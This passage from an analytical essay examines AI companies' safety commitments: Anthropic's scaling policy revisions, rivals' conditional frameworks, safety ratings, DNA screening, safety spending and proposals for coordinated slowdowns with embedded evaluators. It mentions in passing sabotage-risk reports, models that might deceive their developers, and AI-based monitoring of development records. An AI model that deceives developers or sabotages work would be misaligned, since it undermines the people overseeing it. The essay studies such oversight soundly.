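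Anthropic had revised the definition of this threshold in April and again on 8 July. The July revision required AI progress to be speeding up overall, whereas previously it was enough for AI tools to be making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. METR checked whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold as of a date only a week later. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. Anthropic's public report had said only that the factor was less than 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

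With figures this close, whether a company has to act depends on the exact definition. Such late changes can be innocent, since people often discover that a definition is ambiguous only when they apply it. Anthropic also publishes each new version with the changes marked. But it writes the definition, collects most of the data and makes the decision, and all three would be easier to trust if somebody else did at least one.

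Under the 2025 versions, Anthropic would have needed matching safeguards in place before training or deploying a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. Now it plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour, to assess its models' alignment systematically, and to publish reports that outsiders review. These measures are useful, but none requires Anthropic to stop. It did slow down that month, but it could choose the length and terms of the slowdown. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes one of the steps it took.

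### Promises that depend on rivals

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains three promises about competitors, two of which could delay a model. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay the model until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The third promise, to try to match a single competitor's better safeguards, does not commit Anthropic to any delay.

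The policy contains no promise to delay in the case in between, where rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. Anthropic is roughly in this situation, and it is the one in which most people would want a delay. For cases without a promise, the policy is only that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing. This is the stag hunter's strategy in the two-company game described earlier, which is to slow down if the other company does and race if it races. The strategy is reasonable if the company means to follow it, but it cannot start a slowdown.

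A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their own frameworks with exceptions based on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's vaguer framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

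| Developer | What applies by default | What a rival's behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Its full safeguards | It may lower them after a careless release, with a public statement |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Its recommended protocols | It may not adopt them if others do not |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Its own plans, with no duty to delay | It must delay if it has a clear lead or if all its rivals are careful |

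OpenAI's exception is the easiest to check because a public event triggers it and it requires a public statement. It could still lead to a gradual decline in safety standards. A company that only has to be safer than its least careful rival can lower its standards each time that rival does, and other companies can then cite both to justify lowering their own.

The usual justification for such clauses is that safeguards achieve little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. This is fairly convincing for misuse, at least where the other model is as capable and as easy to obtain. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because a rival's badly aligned model does not make a company's own model any safer, and a second badly aligned model adds to the risk of disaster.

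Anthropic's policy places some limits on this reasoning. If the company decides to proceed mainly because competitors already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also explain how the competitors compare and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

### Promises that companies kept

Companies have kept several safety promises that took money or effort. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections required it to develop classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the protections when it could not rule out that a model needed them. Karnofsky's account of how much cooperation this took suggests that it happened because of the company's policy. But Anthropic says it managed this "at reasonable costs", so the episode does not show what the company would do if keeping a promise meant a year's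 delay.

Other promises that companies kept were less expensive. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would publish a report on the danger of sabotage by any later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It also set a deadline of January 2027 to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished the system in October 2026.

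The company has admitted small failures too. In its first year under the policy, it completed one set of safety tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other tests. It responded by allowing six months between tests instead of three, saying that the short interval had led to rushed work. That may well be true, but the change also made the rule easier to follow.

The most expensive promise Anthropic kept was its refusal to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It lost its federal customers as a result, in the same month that it gave up its pause commitment. A company that cared only about money would probably have given in. However, the refusal covered only particular uses of its models, and Anthropic could keep training stronger ones while it held out.

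Developers have also held models back without promising to. In 2019 OpenAI waited about nine months before releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In July 2025 it postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it the following month. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could fix security flaws before attackers found them.

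Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead. These cases make his claim believable, but they also show that such sacrifices usually last weeks or months. A delay that short lets a company study a model and still sell it, or a successor, while there is demand for it.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the dramatic ones, so a more systematic test is to check each promise in a set that many companies made together. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to accept eight commitments, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft, letting outsiders report weaknesses, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. By July 2024, 16 companies had signed.

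*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on these commitments to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of just over 50%. The six companies that scored at least 60% all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. Companies scored worst on protecting models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

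A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Describing its defences in detail could help thieves, and some low scorers are simply secretive. Apple was also the last to sign and did not build the most capable models. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments as much as the companies. Much of the wording was so vague that nobody could say what would satisfy it, and the White House created no way to monitor progress. More than two years later, it was still unclear what many of the signatories had done.

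OpenAI's high score on the White House commitments is compatible with its treatment of the Superalignment team. The commitments called for research on AI's risks to society but didn't specify how much, so OpenAI could score well while falling far short of its own 20% pledge.

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were stricter. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Anthropic's 2026 revision is hard to reconcile with the commitments, which made no exception for what competitors did. However, companies set their own limits and could argue that they had not reached them.

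Eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework when researchers looked in 2025, even though publishing a document is cheap and anyone can check whether a company has done it. Musk's company xAI published a draft in time for the summit and promised a final version within three months, but delivered it in August, about three months late. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available before publishing a safety report on it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing, which Google denied.

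Even companies that published frameworks often promised little in them. Stelling and colleagues scored the promises rather than whether companies kept them, and the best framework got 34%. A company could therefore keep every promise and still fall far short of good practice.

### What safety ratings measure

Two non-profits publish regular ratings of AI companies. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collects evidence on several dozen indicators and asks a panel of independent experts to grade each company. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

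SaferAI, a French organisation, rates how AI companies manage risk, using criteria from industries with more experience of managing it. Its 2025 ratings gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Meta was slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in these ratings but well behind it in the AI Safety Index, so the order depends partly on what each organisation counts.

Both ratings rely heavily on what companies publish or tell the raters, and a company can raise its score by writing down what it already does. Some of the evidence has little to do with safety practices. For example, the Future of Life Institute gives its panel a record of leaders' public warnings as one indicator, and that record includes the Z.ai chief executive's signature on a statement the institute itself organised.

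The raters' funding could bias them, just as the companies' interests could bias the companies. The Future of Life Institute received most of its money from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who donated hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of another cryptocurrency in 2021. Musk paid for its first research grants in 2015, but his company's poor grades suggest that it has not received much favourable treatment in return. A more likely source of bias is the institute's campaigning for strict limits on AI, which would make it awkward to give any developer an A.

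These ratings are most useful for showing which companies disclose the least and how one company changes over time. They cannot show that a C+ company is safer than a D company by any particular amount. They are also poor at detecting broken promises because they combine dozens of indicators. A company that abandoned its most important commitment but published ten new documents could easily improve its score.

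### Which promises last

Cost is the best guide to whether a company will keep a promise, but it does not explain every case.

| Promise | Wording | Cost to the company | Could outsiders check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Exact number, unclear total | Very high | No | Reportedly far short; OpenAI later described it more broadly |
| Anthropic's pause | Clear duty, later safeguards undefined | Possibly very high | Only partly | Replaced before it forced a halt |
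| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | Detailed | Moderate | Partly | Kept, after a late change to the security standard |
| Anthropic's sabotage reports | Specific | Low | Yes | Kept |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Specific | High | Yes, by the customer | Kept |
| Protection of models from theft (White House) | Vague | Moderate to high | No | Little public evidence |
| Safety frameworks (Seoul) | Specific, with a deadline | Low | Yes | 12 of 20 companies published one |

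The Seoul frameworks show that companies can break a promise that is specific, cheap and easy to check if nobody punishes them for it. Anthropic's refusal to give in to the government shows that a company can keep an expensive promise. Breaking that one would have taken a single decision, which employees, customers and reporters would all have noticed. OpenAI, however, could break its pledge through many small refusals, each of which a busy manager could justify. Promises to spend money or computing power over several years are especially easy to break this way.

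Overall, competitive pressure explains the record better than the view that companies made safety promises only for publicity. Anthropic kept most of the promises it could keep without falling behind, and dropped the one that could have forced it to stop while its rivals continued. A company that wanted only a good reputation probably would not have announced that change. Competition explains less well why OpenAI refused to provide small amounts of computing power and why eight companies failed to publish a document.

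OpenAI could have made its computing pledge easier to check by stating the total in chip-hours, publishing the amount used every quarter and letting an auditor confirm it. The company might still have decided that the promise was too expensive, but the researchers it had recruited would have found out within months.

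## Whether safety measures are missing or merely unused

Some people who worry about AI say that nobody knows how to align systems far more capable than humans, so willingness to act would not be enough. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, might not have found a way to control a superintelligence even if the company had given it all the computing power it promised. Others say that companies and governments are ignoring useful measures they could afford today.

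Safety measures may be unused against some dangers and missing against others. A person who wants to use AI to make a biological weapon needs a model that will help and a supplier that will sell the materials. Developers know how to filter a model's answers, and suppliers know how to check their customers, though neither method is perfect. Nobody has a comparable method for a superintelligence with its own goals, and the head of Anthropic's alignment research says the company has no plan for such a system yet.

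Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, with 4 percentage points from misuse and 6 from loss of control. Measures that halved the risk from misuse would lower the total to 8%, which would be a large benefit but would leave most of the danger. But a company that cannot make a system safe can still decline to build it, so the lack of a method does not excuse going ahead.

### What 76 experts thought would work

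In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts about 27 measures that developers could take. They drew the measures from research papers, company documents and policy proposals, and refined the list after a workshop with AI safety researchers. Of the 303 experts they invited, 76 completed the survey. The invited experts specialized in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

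The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health such as biological weapons, and harmful bias. They could also mark a measure as infeasible if the science behind it was not ready. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks for the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend.

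| Measure | Agreed that it would reduce the risk | Thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% | 99% |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% | 98% |
| Outside check on the company's own tests | 63–83% | 97% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | 99% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59–79% | 99% |
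| Danger limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% | 97% |
| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% | 98% |

Few experts called even the most doubted measures infeasible. The figure was about 9% for identity checks on customers and 8% for "unlearning", which means removing a dangerous ability from a trained model. This supports the view that much of the gap comes from failing to use what people already know. Stelling and colleagues' ratings also support this view, since the typical company had promised far less than its competitors had already shown to be possible.

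Almost two-thirds of the experts included independent audits among the ten measures they would combine. California dropped SB 1047's audit requirement from SB 53 but kept incident reports and whistleblower protections. Technical difficulty does not explain that choice well. Audits cost developers more than the measures California kept, and they let an outsider contradict the company before it releases a product.

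The survey makes these measures look somewhat more ready than they are. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Several experts pointed out that auditors have no standard methods for evaluating models. The percentages also show only how many experts expected a measure to help, so even if 87% think an audit would reduce a risk, the reduction could be small.

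Only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, so the survey may have missed practical problems that developers would notice. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. Most importantly for catastrophic risk, none of the four risks was loss of control, so the experts' confidence tells us little about whether anyone could align a superintelligence.

### What safety frameworks leave out

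A broader collection shows that proposals cover the problem unevenly. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extracted 831 measures from 13 widely discussed documents dated 2023 to 2025. The documents included government guidance, SB 1047, a draft of the EU's code of practice and the survey by Uuk and colleagues.

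Operational processes, such as testing models and monitoring them after release, made up 36% of the 831 measures, governance 30%, transparency 21%, and technical or security measures 12%. Only nine measures, about 1%, were methods of aligning a model with human values and intentions. Another 38 were technical safeguards that constrain what a model does, which could help contain a badly aligned system without correcting its goals.

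Most measures on the list therefore help people discover a danger, report it or decide who should respond. They work best when there is a known response. For example, a developer can add filters if a test shows that a model gives out instructions for making a pathogen. But if a test shows that a very capable model is deceiving its developers, they may have no reliable way to correct it, and the useful response may be to stop.

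The 1% figure is weak evidence that alignment is unsolved. Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of entries does not show how important a measure is, and a single entry could represent a huge research programme. The figure also depends on which documents they chose. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the British government supplied 45% of the entries, and people who write official guidance have good reason to favour procedures that an organisation can adopt immediately.

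The length of the list can also mislead, because some of the 831 measures are still closer to aims than to instructions. All 13 documents mention risk management, but they differ on what it includes. In an earlier survey that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26% of experts answered "I don't know" when asked about one version of it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a much more concrete measure. Biologists routinely send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. A criminal could use the same service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. AI makes this more worrying because it can supply some of the expertise the criminal lacks, but the criminal still has to obtain the physical material.

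A supplier that screens an order compares the genetic sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. The supplier also keeps a record of the order, so investigators can trace material that passed screening. It can do all this without knowing whether the customer used AI, or which model.

The idea of screening nucleic acid orders is more than 20 years old. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 alerted people to the danger, and that private organisations had written screening software by the mid-2000s. Leading suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards. Many large suppliers now screen orders, but a criminal can still order from any supplier that does not.

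Screening appears to be cheap. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, and notes that free software has reduced the cost. The benefit depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows well. If the true danger were less than about 29% of what the analysts assumed, the costs would exceed the benefits, so the margin for error is reasonable but not enormous.

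On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the first US DNA screening policy to include verification and penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in a laboratory, must not run any job that an approved screening program has not authorised.

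A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them can skip screening. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend the requirement to the whole market.

| Place | Position on screening |
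|---|---|
| United States | Required for buyers with federal life sciences funding, in stages until October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed in the European Biotech Act, which was still a proposal in April 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |

The EU's proposal would require screening and reporting, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the proposal's progress. The UK government has so far promoted screening without requiring it.

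Specialists welcomed the American policy but doubted that it goes far enough. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology notes that buyers could evade the rule by splitting an order among suppliers, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that older benchtop machines remain in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work the policy gives it. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI may also help people redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in a database.

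These are reasons to improve screening and combine it with vaccines and hospital preparation, but they hardly explain a delay of two decades. The usual explanations for inaction on AI do not fit well either. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI executives gave up nothing by signing, because other companies would do the screening, but the DNA companies were asking for a rule they would have to follow themselves.

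Competition explains part of the delay. A DNA company that screens carefully has higher costs than competitors that don't, and may lose impatient customers to them. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove that disadvantage. Governments are responsible for most of the remaining delay. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists congressional gridlock and limits on legal authority among the obstacles, despite support from both parties. The White House policy came out 15 months after the president's deadline.

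Sentinel Bio, which funds work to prevent biological catastrophes, wants policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might miss a dangerous order (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even a well-understood measure with few opponents may therefore take almost 30 years to reach most of its market.

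### How much effort goes into safety

Nobody publishes a complete account of spending on AI safety, and the available figures measure different things. Stephen McAleese used grant databases to estimate that spending on existential risk from AI was just over $100 million a year, the Indian news site DT Next reported. Such databases record donations well but miss most of what companies spend on their own staff and computing.

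In 2023, the British government also put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, enough to match a year of grants from donors. The figures for companies are patchier, partly because companies can count ordinary product work as safety.

| Measure of effort | Figure | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for existential risk from AI | Just over $100 million a year | McAleese's count from grant databases | Misses companies' internal spending |
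| Britain's institute | £100 million at the start | Government announcement in 2023 | Not an annual budget |
| Safety's share of AI publications | 1–3% | Estimates that Bengio and colleagues cited in 2024 | Counts papers, not money or quality |
| Superalignment's share of OpenAI's computing power | 1–2% | Press report on a team that closed in 2024 | Covers one team at one company |
| Anthropic employees moving to safety and security | More than 100 | Company announcement in November 2026 | Shows a change, not the total |

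One projection puts total AI investment at 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, which would be roughly $775 billion, or more than 7,000 times McAleese's figure. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it leaves out companies' safety budgets and safety researchers use some of the same data centres. But even if companies spent $5 billion a year on safety, total investment would still be about 150 times as large.

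The ratio alone does not show that safety gets too little money. A bridge builder does not need to spend as much on inspections as on steel. Whether $100 million or $5 billion is enough depends on what more money would achieve.

### How much would be worth spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to answer this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. Average output per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output to eliminate that risk.

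If they spread the cost over 10 to 20 years, it would be roughly 6% to 12% of output a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost almost 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. The calculation counts only people alive today. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, likewise argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to future generations.

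The $100,000 is what complete safety would be worth, and money may not be able to buy it. Jones therefore models the risk that remains after spending as

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)ˢ

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that money could remove, and S is total spending measured in years of national output. The fraction ξ is how much of the removable risk one year's output would eliminate. In the middle case, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one-half, with ten years in which to spend. The first half a percentage point is then beyond anyone's reach, and spending a full year's output would cut the other half to a quarter of a point.

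| Change from the middle case | Best share of output to spend each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |

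The best amount to spend is lower when each dollar achieves little, and also when each dollar achieves so much that society doesn't need to spend as much. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of output a year. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the simulations, but in 33% the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending could do little about it.

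These percentages look too high by Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula in the March 2025 draft appears to include the benefits of ten years' spending but the cost of only one.

A simpler test avoids the problem. Spending 1% of output for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. On Jones's middle assumptions about effectiveness, this spending would remove about one-thirtieth of the initial risk, which is too little if the initial risk is 1% but enough if it is above roughly 2.5%. Someone who accepts the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% could still justify spending 1% of output, provided that most of the danger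 falls within the next decade or so, a time limit that was not part of the researchers' estimate.

One per cent of US output is more than $310 billion a year, and McAleese's estimate of actual spending is about 0.03% of that. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". This is plausible even after correcting the cost. Spending $100 million a year for a decade costs each American about $3, which is worthwhile if it lowers their risk of death by three in ten million. The first few billion dollars would probably also achieve more per dollar than Jones's formula implies, because funders can choose the most promising projects first.

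Whether more money would work depends on the danger. NIST could use extra funds immediately to check DNA suppliers, and a company could pay auditors or run its filters on more products. For alignment, more money would buy researchers and computing power, but nobody can say how much either would reduce the risk. If the missing methods are too hard to find in time, φ is close to zero and the best level of spending in Jones's model is zero. That would be a poor reason to carry on as usual, because the model assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and does not compare spending on safety with waiting until the methods exist.

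## Whether rival developers can slow down together

If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, the surest protection is to delay building it. On the competition view, developers would accept the delay if they could count on their rivals to accept it too. Events in 2026 tested this view, when first the developers' employees and then their chief executives asked for a joint slowdown.

### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

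In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that companies and governments might need more time, but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

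Senior signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, whose employer had argued against the idea of extreme risk. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. Companies in a stag hunt need this before any of them dares to slow down. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for coordination themselves, before the government got involved.

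Altman was also becoming more open to a slowdown. The attack on Hugging Face had led OpenAI to pause its own training, and he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei published a plan with three steps. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He did not insist on this order. He hoped to gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and said that developers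 would keep training models in the meantime.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with him the same day. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major developers, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Agreeing also required little of them, since the parts of the plan that would slow anyone down depended on other companies or on governments.

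Sacks had a point, whatever his motives, when he challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. The two companies had some of the best models in the world, and no law stopped either from slowing down. If they refused, it was because they feared what their rivals would do.

The government's main contribution was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that came out of Trump's lunch with the executives on 29 September. The accord describes several layers of oversight but sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Amodei writes that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The White House had also relied on voluntary promises in 2023, and a year later companies could show, on average, only about half of what those promises called for.

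### Outsiders inside the companies

A company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are slowing down too, but no developer will let a competitor inspect its systems. An outside organisation can inspect them on everyone's behalf, which is why Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators.

Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, test models for dangerous behaviour. The other two, Transluce and Goodfire, study what happens inside models.

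| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff, and other evaluators with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can see | What falls within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Power over publication | The company has no veto but can require narrow redactions | The company can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

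METR's November assessment of Anthropic was an early trial of these terms. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. The gaps were large, but readers know where they are, which makes the assessment better than an ordinary company report.

Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason has some merit, because if Anthropic has found ways to make AI research go twice as fast, publishing them would help every rival do the same and make pacing harder. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason. A government supervisor could avoid the problem by reading everything and publishing little, as bank examiners do.

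METR now works inside both companies, which could be the most useful feature of the arrangements. If the companies made each other a promise, the same people could tell each company whether the other was keeping it, without revealing how the other's models work.

### What the companies did on their own

OpenAI has interrupted its training at least twice. The pause after the Hugging Face attack had ended by 28 August, when the company began training a new model. The second was the September delay, which Lotz reports from OpenAI's announcement. Both followed security incidents, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, so neither is much evidence that it would join a common slowdown.

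Anthropic's delay is different because, according to Amodei, no actual or suspected incident caused it. The company moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Employees it moved to security work helped find and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

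*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial". One critic has put Anthropic's lead over its rivals at less than a month. If so, the delay could lose the company first place, though six weeks is only about 12% of a year and seems modest beside a danger of human extinction. *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) found that even talk of a slowdown, in the September pledges, had unsettled some of the young companies that build their products on these models.

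Anthropic's other new rule is to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, while Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic thinks it can wait when its competitors have to follow the same rule.

Even a 90-day wait would set a company's research back by much less than 90 days, because the company could still use its previous model. It would lose only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days sets the company back by w(1 − 1/k) days.

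| How much faster research goes with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 25% | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Unless each new model is a huge improvement on the last, Anthropic's wait delays it by a few days per model. The wait's main value today is that it gives people two weeks to study a model before that model starts work on its successor. It would matter much more in the situation Amodei fears, where AI builds each new generation without human help and needs only days to do it. If every generation had to wait before working on the next, there could be at most 26 generations in a year under a 14-day rule, six under a 60-day rule and four under a 90-day rule. Twenty-six a year would still be very fast, but Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

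Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had suggested a different rule in June, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The company with the best model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard thinks that the frontier would then, by definition, stop moving and that no company would gain too much power. He is right about power, but the frontier would still move, because the company in second place could use the best model to build a better one, and the company it had overtaken could then do the same. Howard does not want to slow AI down. He aimed his proposal at Anthropic, which he accused of reserving its best model for its own frontier research while warning about where such research leads.

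On the day Amodei announced these steps, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay. They proposed shared safety standards for more powerful models and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. By the end of November, both companies had asked for common limits but had not agreed on any.

### What competition law allows

Rival developers could sign a contract to slow down, but an agreement between competitors to hold back better products looks a lot like a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Executives who break it can go to prison, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses.

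A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether this was true, holding that the law does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. European officials have also punished an agreement to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

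That agreement made the public less safe, whereas a joint pause in AI would be meant to protect the public. A court might well see the difference, but a company cannot be sure of this in advance. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that real and imagined legal risks are already discouraging developers from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It quotes one leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too, a statement that a prosecutor could read as an invitation to collude.

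Still, the law allows several approaches. A company may slow down for its own reasons and may publish what it is doing. Competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law, because US courts protect the right to petition the government. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance how it would treat their plans. The president can also sponsor voluntary agreements between companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against competition claims. Officials used that power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies.

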